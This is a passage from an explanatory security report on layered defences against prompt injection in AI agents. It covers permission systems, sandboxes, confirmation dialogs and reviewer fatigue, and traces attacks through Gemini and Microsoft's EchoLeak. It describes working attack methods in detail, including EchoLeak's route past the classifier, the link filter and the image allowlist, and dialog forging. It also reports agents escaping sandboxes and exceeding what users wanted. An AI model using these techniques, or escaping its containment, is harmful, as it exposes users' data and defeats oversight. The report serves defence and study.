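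If the attacker's text is on the chain, a second procedure may catch it by working down from the top of the page and fixing each element's label before showing the model the next element. A heading such as "Reviews" normally comes before the reviews, so the model can mark everything below the heading as untrusted without reading it. Code then applies the stricter of the two results. It hides content the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted content read-only, and rejects clicks on anything out of bounds.

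To find out how often this could go wrong, Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 pieces were on the way to something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no warning sign before them. That is 0.1% of all untrusted content but 8.7% of the places where it could affect a decision, and an attacker will look for those places. Most of the 94 led to ordinary links, which shouldn't trigger any action on a well-built site. In the other 15, the attacker's text could reach both labelling procedures at once, so taking the stricter result might not help. The counts are approximate because language models annotated the pages.

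In tests, Prismata reduced how often malicious pop-ups got an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini to click on them from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. Adapted versions of the pop-ups, tried on 20 tasks, succeeded 65 to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. However, pop-up ads are a relatively easy case, because few tasks need ads and Prismata can remove them. A second set of attacks provided little evidence about Prismata, since only one of the 42 had worked on the undefended agent.

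Progent's permissions also come from a model that reads tool outputs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's security therefore depends on that model filtering out malicious instructions. The objection seems to concern a version without the solver, but it still applies if someone approves every expansion. Shi and colleagues tested this case on AgentDojo by approving all expansions automatically, and only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. Careful human review brought the rate to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but the value of that review depends on how people behave when an agent interrupts them.

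FIDES has a fixed policy, but its labels can be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the chat, the system treats it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label one tool's output leaves a gap that the policy can't detect.

### Harm within the permissions

An attacker can also ask for something the limits allow. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, found that the attacks that still worked after training often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step of the user's task. In one case, a user asked a coding agent to repair a Python installation, and instructions in a project's README file called for an extra helper program that used MD5, a weak method of computing digital fingerprints of data. The agent repaired the installation, then wrote the helper and ran it.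 In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

*SecPO* did not test permission limits, but they would probably not have stopped the README attack, because an agent that repairs software has to write and run code. A stricter rule would need to distinguish the helper program from the code the task required, which takes the kind of judgment that fixed rules are supposed to avoid.

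The attacks that Progent missed on ASB were similar. Most used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Rules handwritten with that knowledge stopped all the attacks. Prismata excludes fake reviews from its scope when the user has asked for the best-reviewed product. The agent has to read reviews to do the task, and buying the wrong product takes the same clicks as buying the right one.

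### Flaws in the sandbox

Isolation software has bugs and configuration mistakes, and an agent that is good at hacking may find them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses planted in containers, such as excessive privileges and kernel flaws.

Real containment failures also occurred in 2026. OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later disclosed that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. These were not prompt injections, since no outsider had planted instructions, but an attacker who took over an equally capable agent through prompt injection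 could use the same abilities against its sandbox.

A sandbox is less independent of the model when the model can attack it. Injected text then only has to redirect the model, so a sandbox that contains a weak model may fail to contain a stronger one.

### An output filter under sustained attack

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that an output filter in ordinary code held up against an adaptive attacker, while every defense that relied on the model failed. Deep and colleagues gave a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt with three secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. In each round, an attack program sent ten messages directly to the chatbot, scored how much each response leaked and used the most successful messages to write the next ten. The table lists the round in which each defense first leaked badly enough to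 score 0.9 out of 1, which normally meant all three secrets.

| Defense | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern match and model classifier on inputs | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Priority levels in the prompt | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter in code | None in 500 rounds |
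| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

The first row includes a fixed rule, and it failed soonest. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always be incomplete. The output filter's task was much easier because it only had to detect text from one known prompt.

The filter's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter blocked any response that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program detected leaks by searching for much the same text. A response that spelled the token backwards would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The attacking program also received a score of zero for every attempt, so its scores could not have guided it toward encoded answers, even if it had produced one by chance. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding or paraphrase can evade this kind of matching. Most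 of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

In one test, layers that rely on the model were much stronger together than separately. When the researchers combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, below the 0.3 for leaking even one of the three secrets word for word. Each of the five combined defenses had failed badly on its own within 3,000 attacks. However, this was one run against one model, and the test again could not detect encoded answers.

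### Preventing a takeover and limiting the damage

Limits can lower the chance that an injection takes over the agent, or reduce the harm it can do afterwards. The FIDES experiments measured these effects separately. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. When FIDES hid untrusted text in variables but made no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the main model could still open the variables. Adding policy checks stopped those 21.

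Policy checks alone also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but the agent then completed only 20% of its Slack tasks, compared with 48% for FIDES. The ordinary agent read untrusted text early on, and the checks blocked most of what it tried to do next. Hiding the text therefore allowed more tasks to be completed, although the checks could stop the attacks without it.

Blocking an action doesn't remove the injection's influence on the agent. When Progent refuses a call, it returns an error explaining why, so that the agent can adjust and continue. A hijacked agent gets the same explanation and can try a different approach, as it can with feedback from Chrome's Critic. Its remaining permissions then determine how much damage it can do.

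A cap on damage is especially useful when attackers can try repeatedly. Adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues. If an agent can spend at most $50 in total, repeated attempts can't raise the loss above $50. A limit of $50 per payment doesn't cap the total loss, because a hijacked agent can make many payments.

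Shi and colleagues provide some evidence on how a permission limit, Progent, combines with a model that resists injections. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, letting through 2.5% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. With Claude Sonnet 4, which was much more resistant, it reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Letting through 2.5% again would have given a rate of about 0.2%, so the attacks that beat the stronger model may also have been harder for Progent to stop. But on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, the difference is about three successes instead of one, which could easily be chance.

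## User confirmation as a layer

Permission limits can't stop a harmful action if it is of a kind the user's task requires, such as a payment to the wrong account. A confirmation dialog can, if the user notices what is wrong. The dialog first has to be triggered and its text written. The user then compares that text with whatever else they know, and approval allows one action or a whole class of them. A hijacked agent can interfere at each of these steps.

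### What triggers a dialog and how far an approval reaches

In the simplest design, ordinary code asks the user every time the agent calls a certain tool. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Injected text can't suppress this kind of dialog if the code covers every route to the action. But *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that some checkpoints exist only because an instruction tells the agent to ask. An injection that takes over the agent can probably make it ignore that instruction.

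Other products have a separate model decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Google does this for Gemini's high-impact actions, according to *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. This spares the user many pointless questions, but the user never sees an action that the model wrongly considers safe. As with a two-stage classifier, an attack gets through if either the model or the user misses it.

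Many users also approve actions in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of surveyed software practitioners reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. On these users' machines, an injected command may run without a confirmation prompt, even though the product has one.

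### Who writes the dialog

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that coding agents typically write the summary that the user approves. An attacker who controls the agent therefore controls the summary. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated this on Claude Code in 2025 and describes it in *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*. Injected instructions made the agent surround a dangerous command with so much harmless-looking text that the command scrolled out of view. The instructions could also change the one-line description next to the command.

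Anthropic classified the report as outside its threat model. Microsoft declined to treat a related problem in Copilot Chat as a vulnerability, partly because it required several unusual actions from the user. In Copilot Chat, Checkmarx managed to change the dialog's formatting only after the user had answered. These demonstrations show that an attacker can mislead users through a dialog, but they don't measure how many users would be misled.

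A developer can prevent much of this by having fixed code build the dialog from the actual request. For the invoice email, the two designs might look like this:

| | Dialog written by the agent | Dialog built from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Send message? | Send this message? |
| Recipient | Not shown | The full address, with a note that the user has never written to it |
| Attachments | Not shown | 40 files, with their names |
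| Reason | "To finish your mail summary" | Left out, or marked as the agent's own claim |

The code fills in the dialog's recipient and attachments from the same tool call that the mail software will carry out. To make the dialog show a familiar address, the agent would have to send the invoices to that address. The software also must ask again if anything changes after approval. Weng's prototype does this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved action and refusing any action with a different one.

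The attacker can still influence parts of this dialog, such as the file names. So the code should limit the length of file names and show the recipient's address instead of a display name that anyone can choose.

This design suits email, where a few fields describe most of what matters, but shell commands are harder to describe. Weng's prototype translates them into plain statements, for example that a command runs code from the internet. It marks a command as uninspectable if it can't determine what the command does, but lets many uses of trusted tools pass without a prompt. It silently passed 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and every one that passed used a trusted tool. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. A shorter list of trusted tools would let fewer attacks through but interrupt the user even more often.

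The prototype assumes that the agent has no way around it, and Weng did not test whether people understand the dialogs.

### Accurate dialogs for a corrupted task

An injection can also act before the confirmation dialog appears. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right, the file name is ordinary and the dialog is accurate, but approving it sends the data that the user wanted to withhold.

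The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject requests like this one. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the dialog showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
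| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The exact details helped only somewhat, probably because two-thirds of the malicious requests broke the user's instructions only when combined with earlier steps. To judge these requests, the user needs to know where the file's contents came from. In the fourth interface, software traced the contents and showed, for example, that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. The gap between the last two interfaces could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each.

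Even with the best interface, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the malicious requests, although half of the requests they saw were malicious. People who rarely see an attack would probably be less alert. Hossain and colleagues also used the traced history to block actions automatically. In tests with a small open model, this cut the share of runs in which the agent took an unauthorized action from 43.3% to 5.0%.

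The attacker's page may also mislead the user directly. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested six agents and 39 people on 234 web pages with planted content, such as instructions in fine print. The agents were highly vulnerable, and the people also fell for many of the attacks. If a false payment notice fools both the agent and the user, a confirmation dialog that accurately shows the account number won't help unless the user knows the right number or checks it elsewhere.

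### Whether users notice a hijacked agent

People who delegate a task often pay little attention to how the agent does it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, an email made the agent leak private information in an automatic reply and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

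When participants saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% spotted something. A warning beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that stopped the task when the output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so it is hard to judge whether the alert worked better than the constant warning. The participants were not approving specific actions, so these figures measure general alertness and can't be used as the miss rate of a confirmation dialog.

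Watching an agent can even make people notice less than they would alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested whether people noticed manipulative designs on web pages. People supervising an agent reported noticing none in 66% of their answers, compared with 59% for people working alone. Several participants missed actions because they were switching between the agent's written plan and the live page.

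A clearer display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Approval rates and fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. To measure how often users approve dangerous requests, a tester has to know which requests are dangerous.

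Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

In the published counts, the classifier missed 116 commands and the testers caught 6 of those, so together they would miss 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Even if their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, so the main problem was that the testers caught so few commands overall.

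Anthropic benefits from a result that favors its classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own project, because they knew they were in a test environment and none of their own files were at risk. The commands were obviously dangerous, so they are a poor test of whether people can spot a subtle injection.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits older research on habituation, the tendency to stop paying attention to familiar warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people readily accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser security warnings, which found that design strongly affects how well warnings work.

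Results on browser warnings support designing agent confirmations carefully, but the success rates don't carry over to agents because the differences between the two mostly favor the browser. A browser warns when it has detected a possible problem, and the warning text comes from its own code. An agent's permission prompt often appears during routine work, and rejecting it holds up something the user asked for.

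Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models fatigue but does not measure it. The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on n, the number of requests reviewed so far, and C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

chance of a catch = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, n − C))

Turan's model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, after which the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions with C = 25. In this test, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed decline, and real reviewers may tire differently.

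An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by making the agent request many harmless actions before the malicious one. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success when the system asked the reviewer to confirm about 88% of routine actions. When it asked for confirmation of only 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and the attack failed.

Anthropic's testers also got worse as they saw more confirmation prompts, but they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Fatigue during the session therefore explains only a small part of their misses, and asking them less often within a session would probably not have made them careful.

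Suppose one user gets five clear requests a week, reads them all and rejects 90% of the malicious ones, while another gets 300 a day. At the 33 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best interface, reading all 300 would take nearly three hours a day. If the second user reads one in five and approves the rest, they catch only 18% of malicious requests (0.2 × 0.9). If the other layers let 2% of attacks reach the dialog, the first user cuts that to 0.2%, and the second only to about 1.6%.

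### What only the user knows

The best argument for confirmation is that the user may have information that no other layer can get. A classifier can detect that the assistant is about to send invoices to an unfamiliar address, but it can't determine whether that address belongs to the accountant the user hired by phone yesterday.

Anthropic's own classifier has trouble with such cases. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic hides tool outputs and the agent's own prose from the classifier so that neither can influence its decision. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up, whereas the user may recognize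 at once that it is the wrong job.

The experiment with 1,053 testers hardly tested this advantage, because the testers worked in an environment that wasn't theirs and had no private knowledge to apply. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Users also seem to engage more with some questions than with others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger, but they are at least evaluating them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did less to help people correct a problematic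 action once it was visible.

An injection can't shape a plan that the agent makes before reading any untrusted text, as in CaMeL. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. The plan might be to "send the invoices to the accountant", and the agent might then send them to the attacker's address.

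A developer can combine the two. For the invoice email, the user would approve a plan to read the mail and write a summary, and fixed code would let the agent do both without asking again. If the agent then tried to send a message, which is not in the plan, the code would block the message and show the user the recipient and the forty attachments.

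## Tracing an attack through a deployed stack

The number of layers in a product overstates its protection if some layers never act on a given attack, or if one trick defeats several. A developer can get a more useful count, even without test data, by tracing an attack from the attacker's text to the harm it would cause.

### Counting the failures an attack needs

The tracing takes four steps:

1. List the harms an attacker might want, and every path from untrusted text to each of them.
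2. Mark the layers that act on each path. A layer that isn't on the path adds nothing.
3. Group the layers that a single cause could defeat, such as one persuasive story or one bug in a shared component.
4. Count the groups on each path. The weakest path sets the protection, because the attacker chooses which one to take.

If the groups overlap, the count is the smallest number of causes that together defeat every layer on the path. Reliability engineers similarly look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident.

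Suppose the assistant in the invoice example has three learned layers that each miss 10% of attacks. It also shows a confirmation dialog before it sends mail, and the user approves half of the malicious requests. One well-written email might mislead all three learned layers, so a cautious developer puts them in one group:

| Harm | Layers on the path | Groups | Attacks missed if all layers are independent | Attacks missed if each group fails as one |
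|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded invoices | Classifier, model, output check, dialog | 2 | 0.05% | 5% |
| False summary | Classifier, model, output check | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column assumes that a group misses as many attacks as one of its layers does alone, and that the user's mistakes are independent of the group's. The real rate is probably between the last two columns.

A technical detail can remove a layer from an attack's path. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* (2026) describes a judge model that compares an enterprise agent's proposed tool calls with the user's request and the company's rules. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the software passes on while the model is still generating them. A company whose agent streams its responses therefore can't count the judge as a layer of defense, even when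 it's switched on.

In other cases the layer runs but addresses a different attack. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. Google put three layers outside the model. The agent signs every change to the database, a sandbox runs any code the agent writes, and a gateway applies fixed rules to prompts and actions, including limits on transactions.

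The signature exposes anyone who edits the database directly, but an agent fooled by the customer would presumably sign the $10,000 refund itself. The sandbox doesn't help either, because a refund doesn't require the agent's code to escape. Only the gateway's limit would stop the $10,000 refund, and it probably wouldn't stop an undeserved refund of $149.

The count gives every group equal weight, although a well-built allowlist may protect better than several classifiers. The grouping also relies on judgment about which defenses could fail together. Yang's number of equivalent layers is instead based on observed misses, but calculating it requires attack-by-attack results that most companies don't publish.

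### Google's Gemini agent

Google describes the stack for its Gemini assistant in enough detail to trace an attack through it. The description probably dates from around October 2026, when *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) covered the sandbox that Google mentions. In Google's example, a user with a $389 electric bill asks Gemini to look through old statements in their email and check the utility's website.

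Gemini's browser and code run in a virtual machine in Google's cloud. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before they reach the planner. The planner has its own checks for injections, and fixed rules restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Policy Guardian uses fixed rules and a judge model to check shell commands, scripts and file edits. Action Safety Agent checks actions on websites and in connected apps. When Gemini reaches a sign-in page, the user takes over the browser and logs in.

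*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions as the key risks of agents. The table traces one attack of each kind. Entries marked "inferred" follow from what Google says each layer is for, not from an explicit statement or a test.

| Layer | Leaking data through a crafted link | Misusing an account the user has opened |
|---|---|---|
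| Virtual machine | Doesn't stop it (inferred) | Doesn't stop it (inferred) |
| Classifiers before planning | Act | Act |
| Model-level checks | Act | Act |
| Outbound link rules | Act | Don't stop it if the site is allowed (inferred) |
| Policy Guardian | Acts only if Gemini uses code (inferred) | Acts only if Gemini uses code (inferred) |
| Action Safety Agent | Probably doesn't act (inferred) | Acts |
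| User takeover | Doesn't act (inferred) | Doesn't act after sign-in (inferred) |

### A leak through a crafted link

Google gives the example of a spoofed promotional email with hidden instructions to collect details from the user's mail and send them to an outside link. Gemini could do this by writing the details into a web address. The attacker's server would receive them as soon as Gemini opened the address.

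The classifiers, the model-level checks and the link rules all act on this path. The virtual machine keeps the attack away from other computers, but the stolen details are already inside it, and Gemini needs an internet connection to do its work. The Action Safety Agent checks actions that change something, and opening a page usually doesn't change anything.

A note that passes for ordinary business might get past both the classifiers and the model, so it is more cautious to count them as one defense. The link rules count as a second, because a convincing note doesn't change the address a link points to. The attack therefore needs two distinct failures, or three if the classifiers and the model fail for different reasons. Google has not published the joint miss rates needed to tell which count is closer.

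Gemini could also show the crafted link in its answer, where the user might click it. Google wrote in 2025 that it removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers with the help of Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites. An attacker's new site may not look suspicious yet, so the attack's success could depend partly on whether the user clicks.

### Misuse of an open account

Now suppose the user has signed in to the utility's website and handed the browser back to Gemini. One of the emails Gemini reads is a fake notice from the utility, with instructions for customers to complete a billing review by changing the account that receives refunds. The browser is already signed in, so Gemini can make the change.

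User takeover has kept the password from Gemini, but the attacker doesn't need it. The link rules have to allow the utility's website because the task requires it. The virtual machine doesn't help, since the harm happens on the utility's servers. The remaining defenses are the classifiers, the model and the Action Safety Agent, which can ask the user to confirm.

Before an action that changes something on a website, Action Safety Agent compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. Google doesn't specify whether the steps include text from the emails and pages that Gemini read. If they do, the false notice could mislead Action Safety Agent too, and all the learned layers would belong in one group. If they don't, Action Safety Agent probably belongs in its own group, because it would compare the change of refund account with the request of a user who only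 asked why the bill was high.

The confirmation dialog doesn't add a group, because the user sees it only if Action Safety Agent rates the action as serious enough. However, Google says that Action Safety Agent still checks high-impact actions when the user has chosen "Always allow" for a site, so an old approval shouldn't remove this layer.

The attack on the account therefore needs one or two distinct failures to succeed, and Google describes no fixed rule that would block it. Gemini has deeper defenses against an injection that makes it run destructive code. That attack would also have to get past Policy Guardian's rules and judge, and the virtual machine would still limit the damage.

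Google's teams planted injections in documents, emails and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak data, bypass confirmation or misuse its sandbox. They tested the whole system, which is the right way to test these paths, but Google's description gives no success rates.

Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google's servers and command-line tool enforce user confirmation before an outside agent connected to Gmail and Drive sends an email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits. If the type of operation alone triggers the dialog, the user counts as a separate group. A browser agent on a utility's website has no such check unless the utility builds one.

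### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and didn't have to click on anything.

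To make retrieval likely, the researchers repeated the instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. Different parts of the email then matched different questions. The email also had to get past several safeguards:

| Safeguard | How the email got past it |
|---|---|
| Classifier for injections | It addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
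| Removal of outside links from answers | It used a form of link that the filter didn't recognize |
| Allowlist of sites that can supply images | It sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the list |
| Copilot's references to its sources | It told the "recipient" never to mention the email, for compliance reasons |

The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could access in a web address. Links in Markdown, a simple formatting language, usually have the address directly after the link text, and Copilot's filter removed links in that form. Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line, and the filter missed links written that way.

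The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because a browser loads images without a click. The browser would load images only from sites on Microsoft's allowlist, which had about 30 entries. One entry covered a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server.

EchoLeak needed only one email, but it relied on several separate flaws. Ravia counts "three distinct vulnerabilities" in the main attack, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, likewise list bypasses of the classifier, the link filter and the image allowlist. The same business-like wording got past the classifier and persuaded the model, so those two failures share a cause. The link filter and the allowlist failed for unrelated reasons. EchoLeak was therefore closer to a browser exploit chain than to a single text that fools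 every layer.

An earlier version of the attack relied on fewer flaws. Copilot displayed a link, and the data leaked if the employee clicked it. The allowlist covered only images, so it didn't apply. The attacker had to get past the classifier, the model, and the link filter, then persuade one person to click. If Microsoft had repaired only the Teams service, this version would still have worked, whereas a complete repair of the link filter would have blocked both versions.

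An attack that needs three distinct failures can still be easy if each failure is easy to find. Ravia reports that rephrasing easily bypassed the classifier and that several unusual kinds of Markdown got past the filter. The allowlist took more work. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that could relay data, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They found the Teams service only after more searching.

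EchoLeak is also a reason not to trust a layer just because it is ordinary code. The link filter and the allowlist were both fixed rules, but the filter didn't cover every way of writing a link, and the allowlist permitted a destination that would forward data anywhere.

### What Microsoft changed

*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces Microsoft's one-sentence public description of the flaw, an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. INCIBE lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's record, copied in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, lists the flaw under a service that Microsoft hosts, so Microsoft could fix it without customers installing anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed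 that the flaw had affected no customers.

The details of the repair are second-hand. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and "reportedly" added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts.

Removing links from an incoming email takes away an address that Copilot might copy, but an attacker could still try to describe the address in words and have Copilot assemble it. Keeping outside emails away from Copilot is more thorough because the injection never reaches the model, so the later layers don't have to stop it. However, Copilot then can't use those emails to answer legitimate questions.

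Microsoft reported another Copilot vulnerability after this repair. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published that June, describes a command injection that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The description doesn't explain which safeguards failed, so it is unclear whether the new attack resembled EchoLeak.

### What developers claim for layering

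The developers have published claims that their defenses make attacks harder or less damaging, not that the layers' miss rates multiply. In June 2025, Google wrote that its layers were "meaningfully elevating the difficulty, expense, and complexity faced by an attacker". Google DeepMind (2025) concedes that "no model is completely immune" and says it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex for adversaries". Google Cloud recommends combining fixed rules with reasoning-based defenses, which it says "can help prevent catastrophic outcomes while preserving agent usefulness".

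In a post published the month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) promises "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". The promise covers only known methods, and EchoLeak used a kind of link that the filter didn't recognize. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft recommends layering learned and fixed defenses "to reduce the risk and impact of indirect prompt injection".

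OpenAI's stated aims are similar. Anthropic measured how much its safeguards reduced successful injections against Claude Opus 4, but we can't tell from its figures whether the failure rates of the model and the safeguards multiply. To check, we would also need to know how often the safeguards missed attacks that the model resisted by itself.

The claim that layers reduce risk is easier to defend than the claim that their protection multiplies, and EchoLeak doesn't refute the weaker claim. Microsoft's layers forced the researchers to find three flaws instead of one. But a customer can't tell from words like "harder" whether an attacker needs an extra afternoon or an extra year. Deepti Sehrawat, who works on Google's judge model for enterprise agents, warns that its verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them, and advises companies to use it alongside other controls.

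### Counting only controls outside the model

Some critics think a developer shouldn't count the learned layers among a stack's defenses. An SC Media article from the security company Sophos argues that companies should assume an attacker will take over the model and limit the damage with controls outside it, such as restrictions on outgoing connections, separate storage for passwords and keys, and human approval. The author compares this to how companies stopped trying to prevent every malware infection and started designing networks to contain them.

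By this count, the link attack on Gemini has to get past one control, the outbound link rules. The attack on the open account has to get past none, or one if the user's approval counts even though a model decides when to ask for it. EchoLeak got past two, the link filter and the image allowlist. The critics' count is more cautious than a list of layers, but still overstates the protection if nobody checks how each control could fail.

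SC Media acknowledges similar limits. For example, a developer can keep a password away from the model by having separate software add it to each request. But if the agent still chooses the address, an injection can send both the request and the password to the attacker's server. The article's solution is a tool with a fixed destination, where the agent can fill in only a few permitted details, but the author found no single project that provides all the necessary parts.

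How much the learned layers should count depends partly on the attacker. SC Media cites a Google study of public web pages, which found that malicious injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The injections in the study ranged from pranks to attempts to steal data. A classifier may stop many crude injections that attackers never tested against it, so it makes sense to count the classifier as a defense against those. The critics' count is safer for an attacker like Aim Labs, which studies one product for weeks and rewrites the email until it passes.

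Developers can also remove an attack path instead of adding layers to it. Willison attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the lethal trifecta: private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Gemini, for example, never displays images from outside addresses, which blocks the image version of EchoLeak. A relay like the one in Teams wouldn't help an attacker there, so Google doesn't have to find every allowlisted service that could act as one.

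Google has also adopted part of the critics' position for its office software. Two of its executives wrote in November 2026 that "policy checks, data boundaries, and human confirmation have to live in the request path", according to Help Net Security. From February 2027, Google plans to enforce a rule requiring outside agents to reach Gmail, Drive and its other office apps through servers or a command-line tool that apply such checks. This would make the checks harder to bypass, but an attack could still produce a false summary.

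## Measuring the robustness of the whole stack

Counting the separate failures an attack needs gives a rough idea of a stack's protection, but it requires guessing which layers would fail together. A tester can measure this instead, as long as the test suits the question. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three tests that can give very different results: attacking each layer separately, giving every layer identical text, and attacking the assembled stack.

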